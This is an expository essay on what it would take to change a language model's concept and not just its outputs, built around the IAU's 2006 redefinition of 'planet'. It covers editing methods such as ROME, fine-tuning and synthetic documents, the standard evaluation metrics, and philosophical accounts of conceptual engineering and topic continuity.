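# What would count as changing a language model's concept and not only its outputs

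## Concepts, outputs and the ways of editing a language model

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and some of what it learns is wrong or goes out of date. Retraining a large model is expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have worked on ways to make specific changes to a trained model without fully retraining it, such as getting it to name a new prime minister. This is called model editing. The most common form is knowledge editing, which changes the model so that it treats a chosen statement as true.

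Most research on editing language models deals with single facts. An engineer can also give a model a new definition, but success is then harder to recognize, because the model may recite the definition on request and still sort things into kinds as it did before. What further evidence would show that its concept has changed? A concept here is whatever a thinker or system uses to sort things into a kind and to reason about that kind. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, but this working definition is enough to state the problem.

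### The planet example

On 24 August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted in Prague on the definition of a planet. Astronomers had counted Pluto as one since Clyde Tombaugh discovered it in 1930, according to *IAU Planet Definition* (2008). In 2005 they found Eris, an icy body farther out and more massive than Pluto. They then had to count Eris, and perhaps many similar worlds, as planets or set a limit on what qualified, as National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) explains. The resolution that passed (IAU, 2006) sets three conditions: a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighborhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the third, so the IAU put it in a separate class of "dwarf planets" with Eris and Ceres, which left eight planets.

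A hypothetical language model is trained only on text from before the vote. After an engineer edits it, the model recites the IAU's three conditions whenever someone asks what a planet is. If the edit changed the model's concept, some of its other answers should change too, and others should stay the same.

| Question | Before the edit | After a change of concept |
|---|---|---|
| Is Pluto a planet? | Yes | No |
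| How many planets orbit the Sun? | Nine | Eight |
| Is Eris a planet? | Disputed | No |
| Is 2017 OF201 a planet? (with a description) | No clear rule | No, it has not cleared its neighborhood |
| What did astronomers call Pluto in 1930? | A planet | A planet |
| Who discovered Pluto? | Tombaugh | Tombaugh |
| What does "save the planet" refer to? | Earth | Earth |

2017 OF201 is a real object, estimated at about 700 km across in *Discovery of a dwarf planet candidate in an extremely wide orbit* (2025). No text from before 2006 can contain a classification of it, so the model would have to work one out from the description. The discoverers infer an unseen population of similar objects with a total mass of about 1% of Earth's, which is good reason to think that 2017 OF201 has not cleared its surroundings.

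The rows that stay the same matter as much as the ones that change. If the edited model denied that anyone ever called Pluto a planet, it would be wrong about history, and the edit would have gone too far. The word "planet" also has uses that the astronomers did not mean to change. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024) grouped the contexts in which the word occurs and found six groups, including saving the planet and exaggeration. It concluded that the concept would be hard to engineer because changing one use could affect the others. Planets around other stars are a harder case because the 2006 resolution covers only our Solar System. The IAU adopted a separate working definition for them in 2018, so anyone testing the edit has to decide beforehand which answers about them are right.

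In the philosophy of language, a concept's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the rule that determines its extension in every possible situation. Under the IAU's 2006 definition, the extension of "planet" is eight bodies. If Pluto had cleared its orbit, it would be a planet under that definition, but a model that had only memorized the eight names would still classify it as not a planet. An edit that only taught the model that Pluto is not a planet would fall even further short, because the model could still classify Eris as one.

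A small change in a definition can greatly change which things fall under it. In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen (2023) compares the final definition of "planet" with a draft from eight days earlier, which didn't require a planet to have cleared its neighborhood. Under the draft, Pluto, Eris and Ceres would all have been planets.

### Conceptual engineering

Philosophers call this kind of deliberate revision conceptual engineering. Its aim is to improve the concepts people think and talk with, not merely to describe them (Isaac and Koch, 2022, *Foundational issues in conceptual engineering*). In one influential account, Herman Cappelen describes it as an attempt to change the extensions of words by changing their intensions. In *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, Rudolph, Shech and Tamir divide the work into three tasks: describing the concept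 people have now, choosing a better one, and getting people to use it. The last two tasks affect each other, because difficulty in getting people to use a concept can be a reason to reconsider the choice.

For "planet", the first task was to find out what astronomers had meant by the word, which was apparently not very exact. The second was to choose a definition, which they did by a vote in Prague. The third, bringing that definition into use, is still under way twenty years later. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't*, reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a congressional hearing that he wants Pluto reinstated. Editing a definition into a language model resembles this third task, with a machine in place of a community of speakers, because the engineer takes the new definition as given and tries to bring it into use. Whether a revised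 concept is still about the same subject is a separate question, for people and machines alike.

### How a language model produces text

Strictly speaking, as Rudolph and colleagues explain, a language model is a probability distribution over words given the surrounding text:

$$P(\text{word}_n \mid \text{word}_{n-1} \dots \text{word}_{n-k})$$

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. After "In the morning, I enjoy", for example, "coffee" is likely, "sunshine" is less likely, and "transcendental" is very unlikely.

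The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, an attention module adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward module then transforms each vector separately. The network uses the last token's final vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

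A language model computes with weights and activations. The weights are the billions of entries in the matrices inside its layers, and they are the same for every prompt. The activations are the vectors that the network computes from a particular prompt. During training, a program hides a word of existing text, compares the network's guess with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more probable. No one writes in an entry for "planet", so there is no line of code where an engineer could replace the old definition. If the model has a concept of a planet, it has it because of its weights and the activations they produce.

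### Four ways to change what a model says

Prompting changes the text a model reads without changing its weights. The engineer puts the new definition before the question, and the network computes its activations from both. Allen did this with GPT-4. A first prompt gave a definition of "planet" and a description of a celestial body, and asked for an argument that the body was a planet. A second prompt added the argument and asked for a one-word verdict. With the 2006 definition, the verdicts matched the Wikidata database in 98 of 100 cases. But the sample contained fifty planets, of which at most eight can orbit the Sun, so GPT-4 must have repeatedly failed to apply the definition's first condition, that a planet orbits the Sun. What the weights already hold can work against a definition given in a prompt, and the prompt's effect ends when the definition is no longer in the text the model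 reads.

Ordinary fine-tuning resumes training on a few chosen examples. Let $x_e$ be the prompt "The definition of planet is", $y_e$ the new definition and $\theta$ the weights. The training program looks for

$$\theta_e = \arg\max_{\theta} P(y_e \mid x_e; \theta),$$

that is, for weights that make the new answer as probable as possible. Pluto does not appear in this objective, and neither does anything else the model knows, so the training can leave the first untouched and damage the second. Engineers often limit the damage by training only certain layers. With a technique called LoRA they freeze the original matrices and train small additional ones.

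A locate-and-edit method rewrites a small set of weights thought to store a fact. The best known is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a fact is stored, they first corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" in the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The feed-forward modules of the middle layers mattered most.

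The edit itself treats one feed-forward matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A vector $k_*$, the key, stands for the subject, and multiplying it by $W$ returns a value vector that carries information about the subject. Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, describes the steps. ROME averages the key over some fifty prompts with different opening text, then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome". Last, it replaces $W$ with a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that satisfies

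$$\hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

and changes the results for other keys as little as possible. A successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

Both methods suit statements made of a subject, a relation and an object. Definitions fit this form less well, but Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to them in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, using the concept's name as the subject. In an edit to the definition of "planet", the key represents that word. The procedure does not require a change at the key for "Pluto", so if Pluto's classification changes accordingly, that is because of how the network happens to be organized. Thibodeau asked whether ROME edits "the concept or the tokens" and found that a false statement about where cheese comes from, edited into GPT-2, affected some named cheeses but did not carry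 over to "fromage".

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) also continues training, but on many generated documents that all presuppose the statement the engineer wants to implant. For the planet example, these might be a school worksheet with eight planets to color in, a museum's letter about moving its Pluto exhibit, and a stargazing guide that lists Pluto among the dwarf planets. The model therefore trains on the new definition's consequences as well as its wording, which seems closer to how a reader picks up a concept. This also makes testing harder. If the documents give the number of planets, a correct count afterwards may be plain recall, so the tester needs cases like 2017 OF201 that the engineer kept out of every document.

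### Reliability, generalization and locality

Researchers usually judge a model edit by three measures. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave formulas for them. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) uses these formulas for language models, and *ROSE* (2026) uses them, with small changes, for models that also take images. In the formulas, $f_\theta$ is the original model and $f_{\theta_e}$ is the edited one. The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set of test cases.

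Reliability is the rate at which the edited prompt gives the new answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\{(x_e,y_e)\}}\ \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f_{\theta_e}(y'\mid x)=y\}$$

Generalization is the same rate over a neighborhood $N(x_e,y_e)$ of equivalent prompts, such as "How would you define a planet?":

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim N(x_e,y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f_{\theta_e}(y'\mid x)=y\}$$

Locality is the rate at which answers to unrelated prompts, the out-of-scope set $O(x_e,y_e)$, stay as they were:

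$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim O(x_e,y_e)}\ \mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(y\mid x)=f_{\theta}(y\mid x)\}$$

To test generalization on definitions, Wang and colleagues wrote twenty rewordings of the prompt. They drew the locality prompts at random from other concepts. Scoring an answer as long as a definition also requires deciding what counts as a match. One common method checks each token separately, so a model that gets three of four target tokens right scores 0.75. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) showed that the choice of scoring method can change which editor ranks best.

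A model can get full marks on all three measures without any change in how it sorts things. Suppose the engineer leaves the old model exactly as it is and puts a filter in front of it. When a prompt asks for the definition of "planet", in whatever words, the filter returns the IAU's text. Every other prompt goes to the old model:

$$f_{\theta_e}(x)=\begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ asks for the definition of "planet"}\\ f_\theta(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

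Reliability is 1 because the edited prompt gets the new text, generalization is 1 because the paraphrases do too, and locality is 1 because nothing else has changed. But this system still classifies Pluto as a planet and counts nine planets. SERAC, one of the methods that Yao and colleagues compared, has a similar design. It keeps the original model intact, stores the edits separately and uses a classifier to decide which prompts to send to a second model. It scored above 98% on all three measures in one of their tests.

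This problem comes partly from the choice of test prompts, not only from the formulas. A tester could put "Is Pluto a planet?" into the neighborhood $N$, with "No" as the right answer, and the filter would fail. In practice the neighborhood tends to hold paraphrases, and Yao and colleagues complain that these often differ from the original only in minor wording. Locality tests can also penalize a correct edit. If "How many planets are there?" is in the out-of-scope set, a model that has correctly moved from nine to eight loses points, while the filter does not. Random prompts about skyscrapers or publishers avoid that mistake, but they are easy to pass. A more demanding locality set for this edit would include questions closer to the subject, such as who discovered Pluto and what astronomers called it in 1930.

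## When a revised concept is still about the same thing

An engineer can edit a model to use any definition of "planet", whether the IAU's three conditions or "anything that has green polka dots". In *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, Kocurek imagines an astronomer proposing the second definition to the IAU. If both edits worked perfectly, the first would seem to update the model's concept of a planet, while the second would seem to replace it with a different concept under the same word. Philosophers say that the first edit preserves topic continuity, meaning that people are still talking about the same subject after they revise a word's meaning. They disagree about what makes the subject the same, and some doubt that it matters.

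### Strawson's objection to Carnap

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method he called explication, which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that scientists can use to state general laws. The new concept should also be simple and resemble the old one. Thomasson recounts Carnap's example of "fish" in *Conceptual engineering* (2021). The word once covered sea creatures in general, and biologists could generalize better with a narrower concept. The 2006 definition of "planet" fits the same pattern.

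P. F. Strawson replied in 1963 that explication cannot answer the questions philosophers ask about everyday concepts. Someone who wonders what knowledge is wants to understand the concept that people already use, and a more exact substitute doesn't answer that question. In a passage that Kocurek quotes, Strawson wrote that to offer such a substitute is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

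Strawson's original complaint was narrower than the one he is now known for. Koch (2021), in *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*, explains that Strawson compared philosophers to grammarians, who work out the rules that speakers already follow without thinking. For a philosopher doing that work, even a small and sensible revision is beside the point. The astronomers in Prague were revising a concept rather than describing how people already used it. Later writers took from Strawson the worry that a modest revision may keep the subject but one that goes too far will lose it. Someone who edits a model has already decided to revise, so they face this later worry.

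Kocurek sets out the general objection as an argument, which in simplified form runs:

1. Conceptual engineering only ever replaces one concept with another.
2. Replacing a concept changes the topic.
3. Conceptual engineering has to preserve the topic.
4. So conceptual engineering is impossible.

A milder version concludes only that it is a bad idea, because changing the topic is bad. The first step depends on a distinction between revision, in which a concept changes but remains the same concept, and replacement, in which a different concept takes its place.

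### Topics that are broader than meanings

Herman Cappelen argues that a word's meaning can change without changing the topic. His chapter in Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020) starts from the way people report each other's speech. Suppose two people say "Jill is smart" with slightly different comparison groups in mind. The extension of "smart" differs slightly between them, but both have still said that Jill is smart. Cappelen calls this same-saying. He takes it as evidence that topics are coarser than intensions and extensions, so a word's intension can shift, within limits, while speakers keep talking about the same thing. He gives no formula for the limits and treats sameness of topic as a basic notion.

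His approach gives sensible results for both definitions of "planet". A historian can use today's word "planet" to report that astronomers in 1930 said Pluto was a planet, and few readers will be misled. If "planet" meant anything with green polka dots, the same sentence would mean that those astronomers believed Pluto had green polka dots.

Sawyer, in *The role of concepts in fixing language*, accepts Cappelen's examples but argues that they do not explain how a topic survives. When two speakers say the same thing with a word like "tall", the sets of things they apply it to overlap heavily. Without that overlap, the topic changes too. Someone who calls a five-year-old tall and someone who calls a basketball player tall are discussing tallness for different groups. A revised concept, however, can keep its topic with no overlap. Scientists once defined atoms as indivisible and now define them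 as divisible. Nothing can fit both definitions, but on Sawyer's view both are about atoms.

Sawyer concludes that a word needs both a meaning and a concept. The community's practice determines the meaning, and with it the extension. The concept depends on how thinkers are related to some property in the world. It stays the same while practice changes, so a whole community can be wrong about its own subject. On this view, conceptual engineers correct a mistaken theory without changing the concept. A concept in Sawyer's sense is therefore much more stable than whatever a system uses to sort and reason, and even a flawless edit to the system would not change it.

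The old and new extensions of "planet" share eight members, so Cappelen's account easily allows that the topic stayed the same. Sawyer's account is harder to apply, because it depends on whether astronomers before 2006 were tracking some property in nature that the new conditions describe better. If they were, the IAU corrected a mistake about Pluto. If not, the vote was closer to a convention, and it is unclear what kept the topic the same. Jupiter and a spotted tablecloth share no such property, so under the polka-dot definition the word has changed topic, much as "meat" went from meaning solid food in general to meaning animal flesh.

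Koch doubts that we need a separate notion of topic to explain cases like "fish". Many philosophers hold that such words refer to kinds in nature, whatever people believe about them. On that view, "fish" never applied to whales, even when everyone thought it did. So its extension stayed the same, and saying that its topic also stayed the same adds nothing.

McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, treat same-saying as one of six things a revision can preserve or break. Three concern communication: whether people still understand each other when they use the word, whether their disputes are about more than its meaning, and whether they can report what earlier speakers said. Two concern representation: how much of the word's content survives, and whether people can still talk about what mattered to them in using it. The last is whether the word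 still supports the same inferences.

A revised definition can preserve same-saying without preserving what people cared about in the old concept. McPherson and Plunkett's example is the philosopher Peter Railton's proposed redefinition of "good", on which what is good for you is roughly what you would want yourself to want if you knew nearly everything and reasoned perfectly about how to get it. They imagine that people adopt this definition and communicate smoothly, but that the word loses its old role in deciding what to do. People who relied on the word to guide their choices would then have lost what they cared about, even though same-saying could continue. McPherson and Plunkett do not present the case as a refutation of Cappelen, but it is a version of the challenge that same-saying alone does not meet.

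They also point out that some topic survives any change, because topics can be arbitrarily general or contrived. If people decided that "justice" meant shoes, they would still be talking about something that concerns human beings. It is more useful to ask whether the topic tied to the word survives, and for McPherson and Plunkett, how much each kind of continuity matters depends on the interests of the people in the conversation. So a historian who wants to report old claims can call the IAU's definition continuous, while a collector of planetary facts who wants the old content intact can call it a break. The polka-dot definition does badly on all six counts.

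The drawback is that removing a bad feature of the old usage can count as a change of topic because someone is attached to that feature. McPherson and Plunkett accept this because they regard continuity as only one consideration among several. The drawback suggests that anyone testing a model should report the six separately, since a single score would hide how the tester weighed them.

### What the concept is for

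Other philosophers look at a concept's function, meaning what it does for the people who use it. Amie Thomasson, in the volume edited by Burgess and colleagues, gives the example of marriage. If one legitimate function of the concept is to mark close relationships that a society wants to protect with a special legal status, then including same-sex couples serves that function better. The concept's extension changes, but the revision looks like an improvement and not a change of subject. According to Kocurek, Prinzing holds the stricter view that a concept's function makes it the concept it is, so a revision preserves the topic if and only if it preserves the function.

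Cappelen doubts that concepts have functions that could settle whether a revised concept is still about the same thing. He says the function of "salmon" is to let people talk about salmon, and that this cannot settle whether a revised word "salmon" is still about salmon. Thomasson replies with two ideas from the philosophy of biology. A thing's function may be what its predecessors did that explains why things of its kind still exist, or what it now contributes to a larger system. Neither kind of function depends on anyone's intentions. A word can also have a function even though people use it in many ways, just as a dog's mouth has a function even though the dog does many things with it.

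Several things could fix the function. Koch notes that Prinzing appeals to the purpose for which a concept was designed, Thomasson leans toward the history that kept it in use, and Haslanger looks to its role in a present system. These could differ for "planet". The IAU designed its 2006 definition to classify bodies in the Solar System, but the word had already been in use for a long time, and schools rely on it for a short list of the main bodies that orbit the Sun. Unlike the polka-dot definition, which serves none of these purposes, the 2006 definition arguably serves them all.

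A definition can also serve one purpose at the expense of another. The IAU's earlier draft definition of "planet" didn't require a planet to clear its neighborhood. That might have suited a scientist who compares round worlds, but the longer list of planets would have been worse for a school. The philosopher Jennifer Nado accepts that a good revision may drop, trade off or combine functions. Kocurek answers that this only postpones the problem, because it leaves open how much of the old function a revision must keep.

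Sometimes an engineer should deliberately change a concept's function. Koch observes that people have used some concepts to sustain racist or sexist oppression, and that nobody should want a successor to do the same. Thomasson lists four situations that call for conceptual engineering: a concept leads to paradoxes, fails at its function, serves a function that people should reject, or has to serve a new one. In the last two, a revision succeeds only if it changes the function, so preserving the function cannot be a condition on every good revision, and Thomasson does not say that it is. She thinks that what counts as the same concept is up to us and depends on our purposes. Someone tracing a word's history may care about its descent, while someone else may care about its extension or its inferential role, the pattern of inferences that lead to and from its use.

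Sally Haslanger's chapter "Going On, Not in the Same Way", also in the volume edited by Burgess and colleagues, makes a more limited claim about function. In her account, a concept's content is a way of dividing up possibilities, and having the concept means being able to use that division in activities such as noticing, sorting, remembering and inferring. People can improve a concept by understanding the same division in more detail. William III of England could think about war with France but not about nuclear war, yet he shared a broad concept of war with people today.

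People can also move the division. If a concept's content makes it the concept it is, moving the division replaces it with a different concept. Haslanger suggests that for some concepts the role is essential but the content can change. The concept of a family, for example, helps people organize domestic life. For generations in the United States it covered a husband, his wife and her biological children, and it now covers many other households. Haslanger counts this as a revision of the same concept because its role stayed the same when the division moved.

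She does not extend the claim to all concepts. Inquirers sometimes rightly keep the clear examples and change their idea of the concept's purpose, and sometimes they do the reverse. The IAU revised the concept "planet" if what matters is its role in classifying the Solar System, but replaced it if what matters is the nine familiar examples. The polka-dot definition keeps neither the role nor the examples, so it replaces the concept on either view.

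People disagree about which role is essential to a concept, which is a difficulty for Haslanger. Her example is Albert, who counts only married heterosexual couples and their biological children as families, and who may read the tradition behind the word quite differently from other people. Haslanger accepts that a tradition may have no single best interpretation and that choosing how to continue it involves value judgments. An engineer could therefore hardly expect to discover the essential role of "planet" by testing a model, but could reasonably stipulate one before testing.

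### Which question the new definition answers

Kocurek grants that conceptual engineering always replaces concepts but denies that replacement has to change the topic. He distinguishes conceptual tools from the roles they fill. If concepts are intensions, the tool is an intension and its role is to be the meaning of a certain word. An engineer can then redefine an old word by giving it a new intension, as the IAU did with "planet", or relabel an old intension by giving it a new word, as the IAU would have done if it had kept the old category under the name "classical planet".

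Whether either of these changes the topic depends on the question people are trying to answer. Kocurek borrows a model from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a question sorts possible worlds into groups that agree on the answer. Let $I_w(\text{planet})$ be the intension that the word "planet" has in world $w$. The question of what "planet" should mean puts two worlds in the same group exactly when the word has the same intension in both:

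$$w \sim w' \iff I_w(\text{planet}) = I_{w'}(\text{planet})$$

A proposal is on topic if it picks out one of these groups or several of them together. "Give 'planet' the IAU's new intension" is on topic because it picks out exactly one. "Call the old category 'classical planet'" is off topic because worlds where people do this can still differ over what "planet" means. If the astronomers had instead been looking for a new name for the old category, the second proposal would be on topic and the first would be off topic.

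On this account, even the extreme case is on topic, because giving "planet" the intension of things with green polka dots also picks out exactly one group. Kocurek compares this definition to suggesting dinner inside an active volcano, which does answer the question of where to eat. If this account is right, staying on topic is a very weak condition, and an engineer needs other grounds for rejecting a bad definition.

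Kocurek anticipates the objection that this solves the problem only in theory, since people who ask "What is a planet?" usually want to know about planets. Kocurek replies that the question has two readings. A child filling in a worksheet wants facts about what the word already picks out, while an astrophysicist who asks it at an IAU meeting is opening a debate about how to use the word. A new definition answers the astrophysicist's question but changes the subject of the child's. Most users of an edited model are presumably in the child's position. The engineer who installs the polka-dot definition may have stayed on topic, but a user who asks the model about planets gets an answer about something else.

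### Whether topics matter at all

Koch argues that conceptual engineers should stop worrying about whether a revision changes the topic, because that worry combines three separate questions: whether the revision is justified, whether it leaves the same concept in place, and whether to keep the old word.

Koch uses a thought experiment to show that whether a change to a concept is justified doesn't depend on whether it is still the same concept afterward. Two philosophers persuade their community to count information stored on an easily accessible device as part of what a person believes. A third philosopher then convinces everyone that this change replaced the old concept of belief instead of revising it. The reasons for adopting the new concept are still as good as they were before.

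Kate Manne's proposal to revise the meaning of "misogyny" counts against using same-saying as a limit. She proposes that the word should mean the hostile social forces that police and enforce a patriarchal order, rather than individuals' hatred of women. Someone who uses the old meaning cannot accurately report Manne as saying that misogyny is a social force. Koch thinks the proposal may still be worth adopting if those forces are what people need to think about. It may even be worth keeping the old word because of the attention and emotional reactions it brings.

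On this view, the IAU needed good reasons for its definition of "planet" but did not also need to show that the topic had survived. The polka-dot definition fails because nobody has any use for it. Kocurek objects that topics are still useful for explaining which proposals address the task at hand. They may disagree less than it seems, since both think that what an engineer has to preserve depends on the project. Koch cites W. V. O. Quine's description of explication, in which philosophers identify the functions that make an expression worth the trouble, find a substitute that performs them, and treat everything else as "don't-cares".

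Koch's argument is about whether to adopt a new concept, but a tester starts work after someone has made that decision. The tester can leave open whether the old concept survives in some deep sense, but still needs to know which old answers are among Quine's don't-cares and which the edit should have left unchanged.

### What to settle before testing an edit

These philosophers write mostly about words that a whole community shares. Editing one model does not change how anyone else uses "planet", so the philosophers' views on how public meanings change do not apply directly. Their disagreement about what a revision must preserve is still relevant, because the answer can determine whether a model's revised concept counts as being about the same thing.

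Suppose two edited models apply their new definitions with complete consistency, one using the IAU's conditions and the other using green polka dots. Whether each edit revised or replaced the old concept depends on what the editor meant to keep.

| What the author means to keep | Test question | IAU definition | Green polka dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the word | What does "planet" mean? | New definition: revision | New definition: revision |
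| The ability to report old claims | Did Tombaugh think Pluto was a planet? | Yes: revision | No: replacement |
| The clearest examples | Are Mars and Jupiter planets? | Yes: revision | No: replacement |
| The whole old extension | Is Pluto a planet? | No: replacement | No: replacement |

An author who wanted to keep only the word "planet" would have to count the second model as a complete success, because it does exactly what the new definition requires, including denying that Jupiter is a planet. Someone who expected the model to go on talking about planets would count the same answers as a serious failure. More testing would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about how the model behaves.

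The same problem can arise with a sensible definition. Suppose the model with the IAU's definition says that Pluto is not a planet but still puts Pluto with Mars and Jupiter when asked for the Sun's "major worlds". It may have kept its old concept and moved it to a new label. If the author wanted the old grouping to remain available under another name, as in Kocurek's "classical planet" case, this is what should happen. If the author wanted the model to stop sorting Pluto with the eight planets, the edit has failed, even though every answer containing the word "planet" is correct.

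Whoever makes an edit should therefore write down, before anyone tests it, what has to stay fixed and what has to change. In the planet example, what astronomers said in 1930 has to stay fixed and the number of planets has to change.

The two lists also determine which prompts test locality and which test generalization. "How many planets are there?" tests generalization for this edit, but it would test locality if the edit only added "dwarf planet" as a name for some of the nine planets.

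## Changing a concept or changing beliefs that use it

Suppose that, after an edit, a model answers "No" when asked whether Pluto is a planet, where before it answered "Yes". Two different changes could produce this new answer. The model may have always used "planet" for bodies that dominate their orbits, and the edit added the information that Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies. In that case, the model has a new belief about Pluto but the same concept of a planet. Or the model may already have had that information but counted any large round body that orbits the Sun as a planet, and the edit made its rule stricter. In that case, its concept has changed.

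People's statements can be just as ambiguous. *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder, 2023) gives the example of a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. The philosopher could be describing the concept of war that people already have, making a claim about war itself, or proposing that people adopt a new concept.

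Philosophers often handle such cases by distinguishing a concept from a conception, the set of beliefs someone holds about a kind. A child who believes every planet has rings can share the concept of a planet with an astronomer who knows better, although their conceptions differ. *The distinction between generic and specific concepts* (van de Poel, 2025) also includes in a conception the typical ways people apply the concept.

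On this usage, much conceptual engineering looks like the revision of conceptions. One of van de Poel's examples is the control of self-driving cars, for which engineers could choose between two conceptions. On the first, a person controls a car if they can causally influence what it does. The second also requires the car to respond to the person's reasons. Lalumera (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering of Medical Concepts*, argues that when medical researchers debate questions such as whether obesity is a disease, the right target for revision is experts' conceptions, which experts write down in documents and guidelines. The IAU's resolution is also a written document. If the astronomers revised only their conception of a planet, an engineer who copies their definition into a model should expect to change only the model's conception. Deciding whether the astronomers revised only their conception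 would require distinguishing the beliefs that make up a concept from the beliefs that merely use it.

### Quine's doubts about definitions

Philosophers traditionally drew this line between analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic sentences, whose truth also depends on how the world is. "Bachelors are unmarried" is the usual example of an analytic sentence, and "Jupiter has moons" is synthetic. If the line were sharp, an edit would change a concept if it changed which sentences were analytic for the model, and otherwise it would change only beliefs.

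W. V. O. Quine attacked the distinction in 1951. He argued that philosophers explain analyticity by appeal to sameness of meaning, and then explain sameness of meaning with notions that already presuppose analyticity. He also argued that people test their beliefs against experience in groups. When an observation conflicts with a group of beliefs, they have to give up at least one, but logic does not determine which, and they can give up even a sentence that has served as a definition. After finding Eris, astronomers could accept more planets or change their rule for what counts as one, and no observation settled which of their sentences about planets had been the definition.

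Carnap, who defended the distinction, wrote in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955) that the oldest chemistry books contained many statements about a substance such as sulfuric acid, with no clear sign of which ones defined it, and that chemists singled out the molecular formula only later. Language models learn from similar text, such as writing about planets from before 2006. The IAU's resolution is labeled a definition, but fine-tuning makes the words of that definition more probable in the same way as it would the words of a sentence about Jupiter's moons.

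Quine later suggested that a sentence is a definition only on the occasion when people adopt it as one, and that it does not keep this status afterward. This fits model editing well, because the engineer intends to install a definition, but the edited weights need not encode it differently from any other statement.

H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people can easily sort new examples. Listeners would not believe someone who said that a three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, but they would not know what someone meant by saying that a three-year-old is an adult. A follower of Quine can accept this contrast but treat it as a difference of degree, because giving up "three-year-olds are not adults" would require people to revise far more of their other beliefs.

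A difference of degree between changing a concept and changing a belief that uses it may be enough for testing a model. Far more of the model's other answers depend on what a planet is than on how many moons Pluto has. This difference also affects how much we can learn about concepts from experiments on factual edits. Those experiments are relevant because when an engineer changes either a fact or a definition, other statements should change with it. But more should change with a definition, so replacing an isolated fact is an easier test of an editing method.

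### Concepts as patterns of inference

According to one family of accounts, a concept is its inferential role. Under the IAU's definition, we can no longer infer that a body is a planet just because it is round and orbits the Sun, but we can infer that a planet has cleared its neighborhood. On these accounts, an edit changes the model's concept if the model starts making the new inferences and stops making the old ones.

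In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that such an account suits language models. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who grounds meaning in the norms that govern inferences among speakers rather than in a link between words and things. This lets them set aside whether a model has a mind. One difficulty is that a test records only the inferences a model makes, while Brandom's norms concern the inferences speakers ought to make. Arai and Tsugawa look for a source of norms in the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. But a rater who prefers one answer to another is not necessarily setting a rule for how to use the word "planet".

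Saying a correct sentence is not enough to show that the speaker believes it. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs. T, who had worked for his family. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In old age she gradually lost her memory, until she no longer knew what a president does or who George Washington was. Weeks before her death she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is. Stich asked people whether she still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and almost everyone said no.

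A model that recites the IAU's three conditions and then counts nine planets seems to be in a similar position. But Stich was criticizing the view that a belief's identity depends on its potential causes and effects, including those it would have if the person held other beliefs. He imagines beliefs as sentences on a small screen in the head and the illness as erasing nearly all of them. If someone restored the erased sentences, "McKinley was assassinated" would again combine with them and lead to the conclusion that McKinley is dead. The sentence still has its potential role, so this view implies that Mrs. T still has the belief. Stich concludes that our ordinary judgments about belief also depend on the other beliefs a person actually has.

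This suggests a way to diagnose an edited model. If the model recites the new definition but has no information about Pluto's neighbors, a tester can put that information in the prompt. If the model then concludes that Pluto is not a planet, the definition already had the right potential role and lacked only supporting beliefs. If the model still calls Pluto a planet, it probably doesn't use the definition when it reasons about planets.

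Paul, a character Stich invents, is a better comparison for a disconnected definition. Paul somehow acquires one sentence from a future science, "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers," but none of the theory behind it. He may say the sentence aloud, but most people would deny that he shares the future scientists' belief. The edited model also still has a full set of old beliefs about planets that conflict with the new sentence, a problem Paul may not have.

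If supporting beliefs matter, it is hard to say which ones. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* defines holism as the view that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. Block finds some versions extremely implausible because they imply that a word's meaning changes whenever any belief a person expresses with it changes. A model that learned of a new moon of Neptune would then have a new concept of a planet, and so would a model that had only learned to recite the definition. Every edit would change the concept, and two people would be unlikely to share one.

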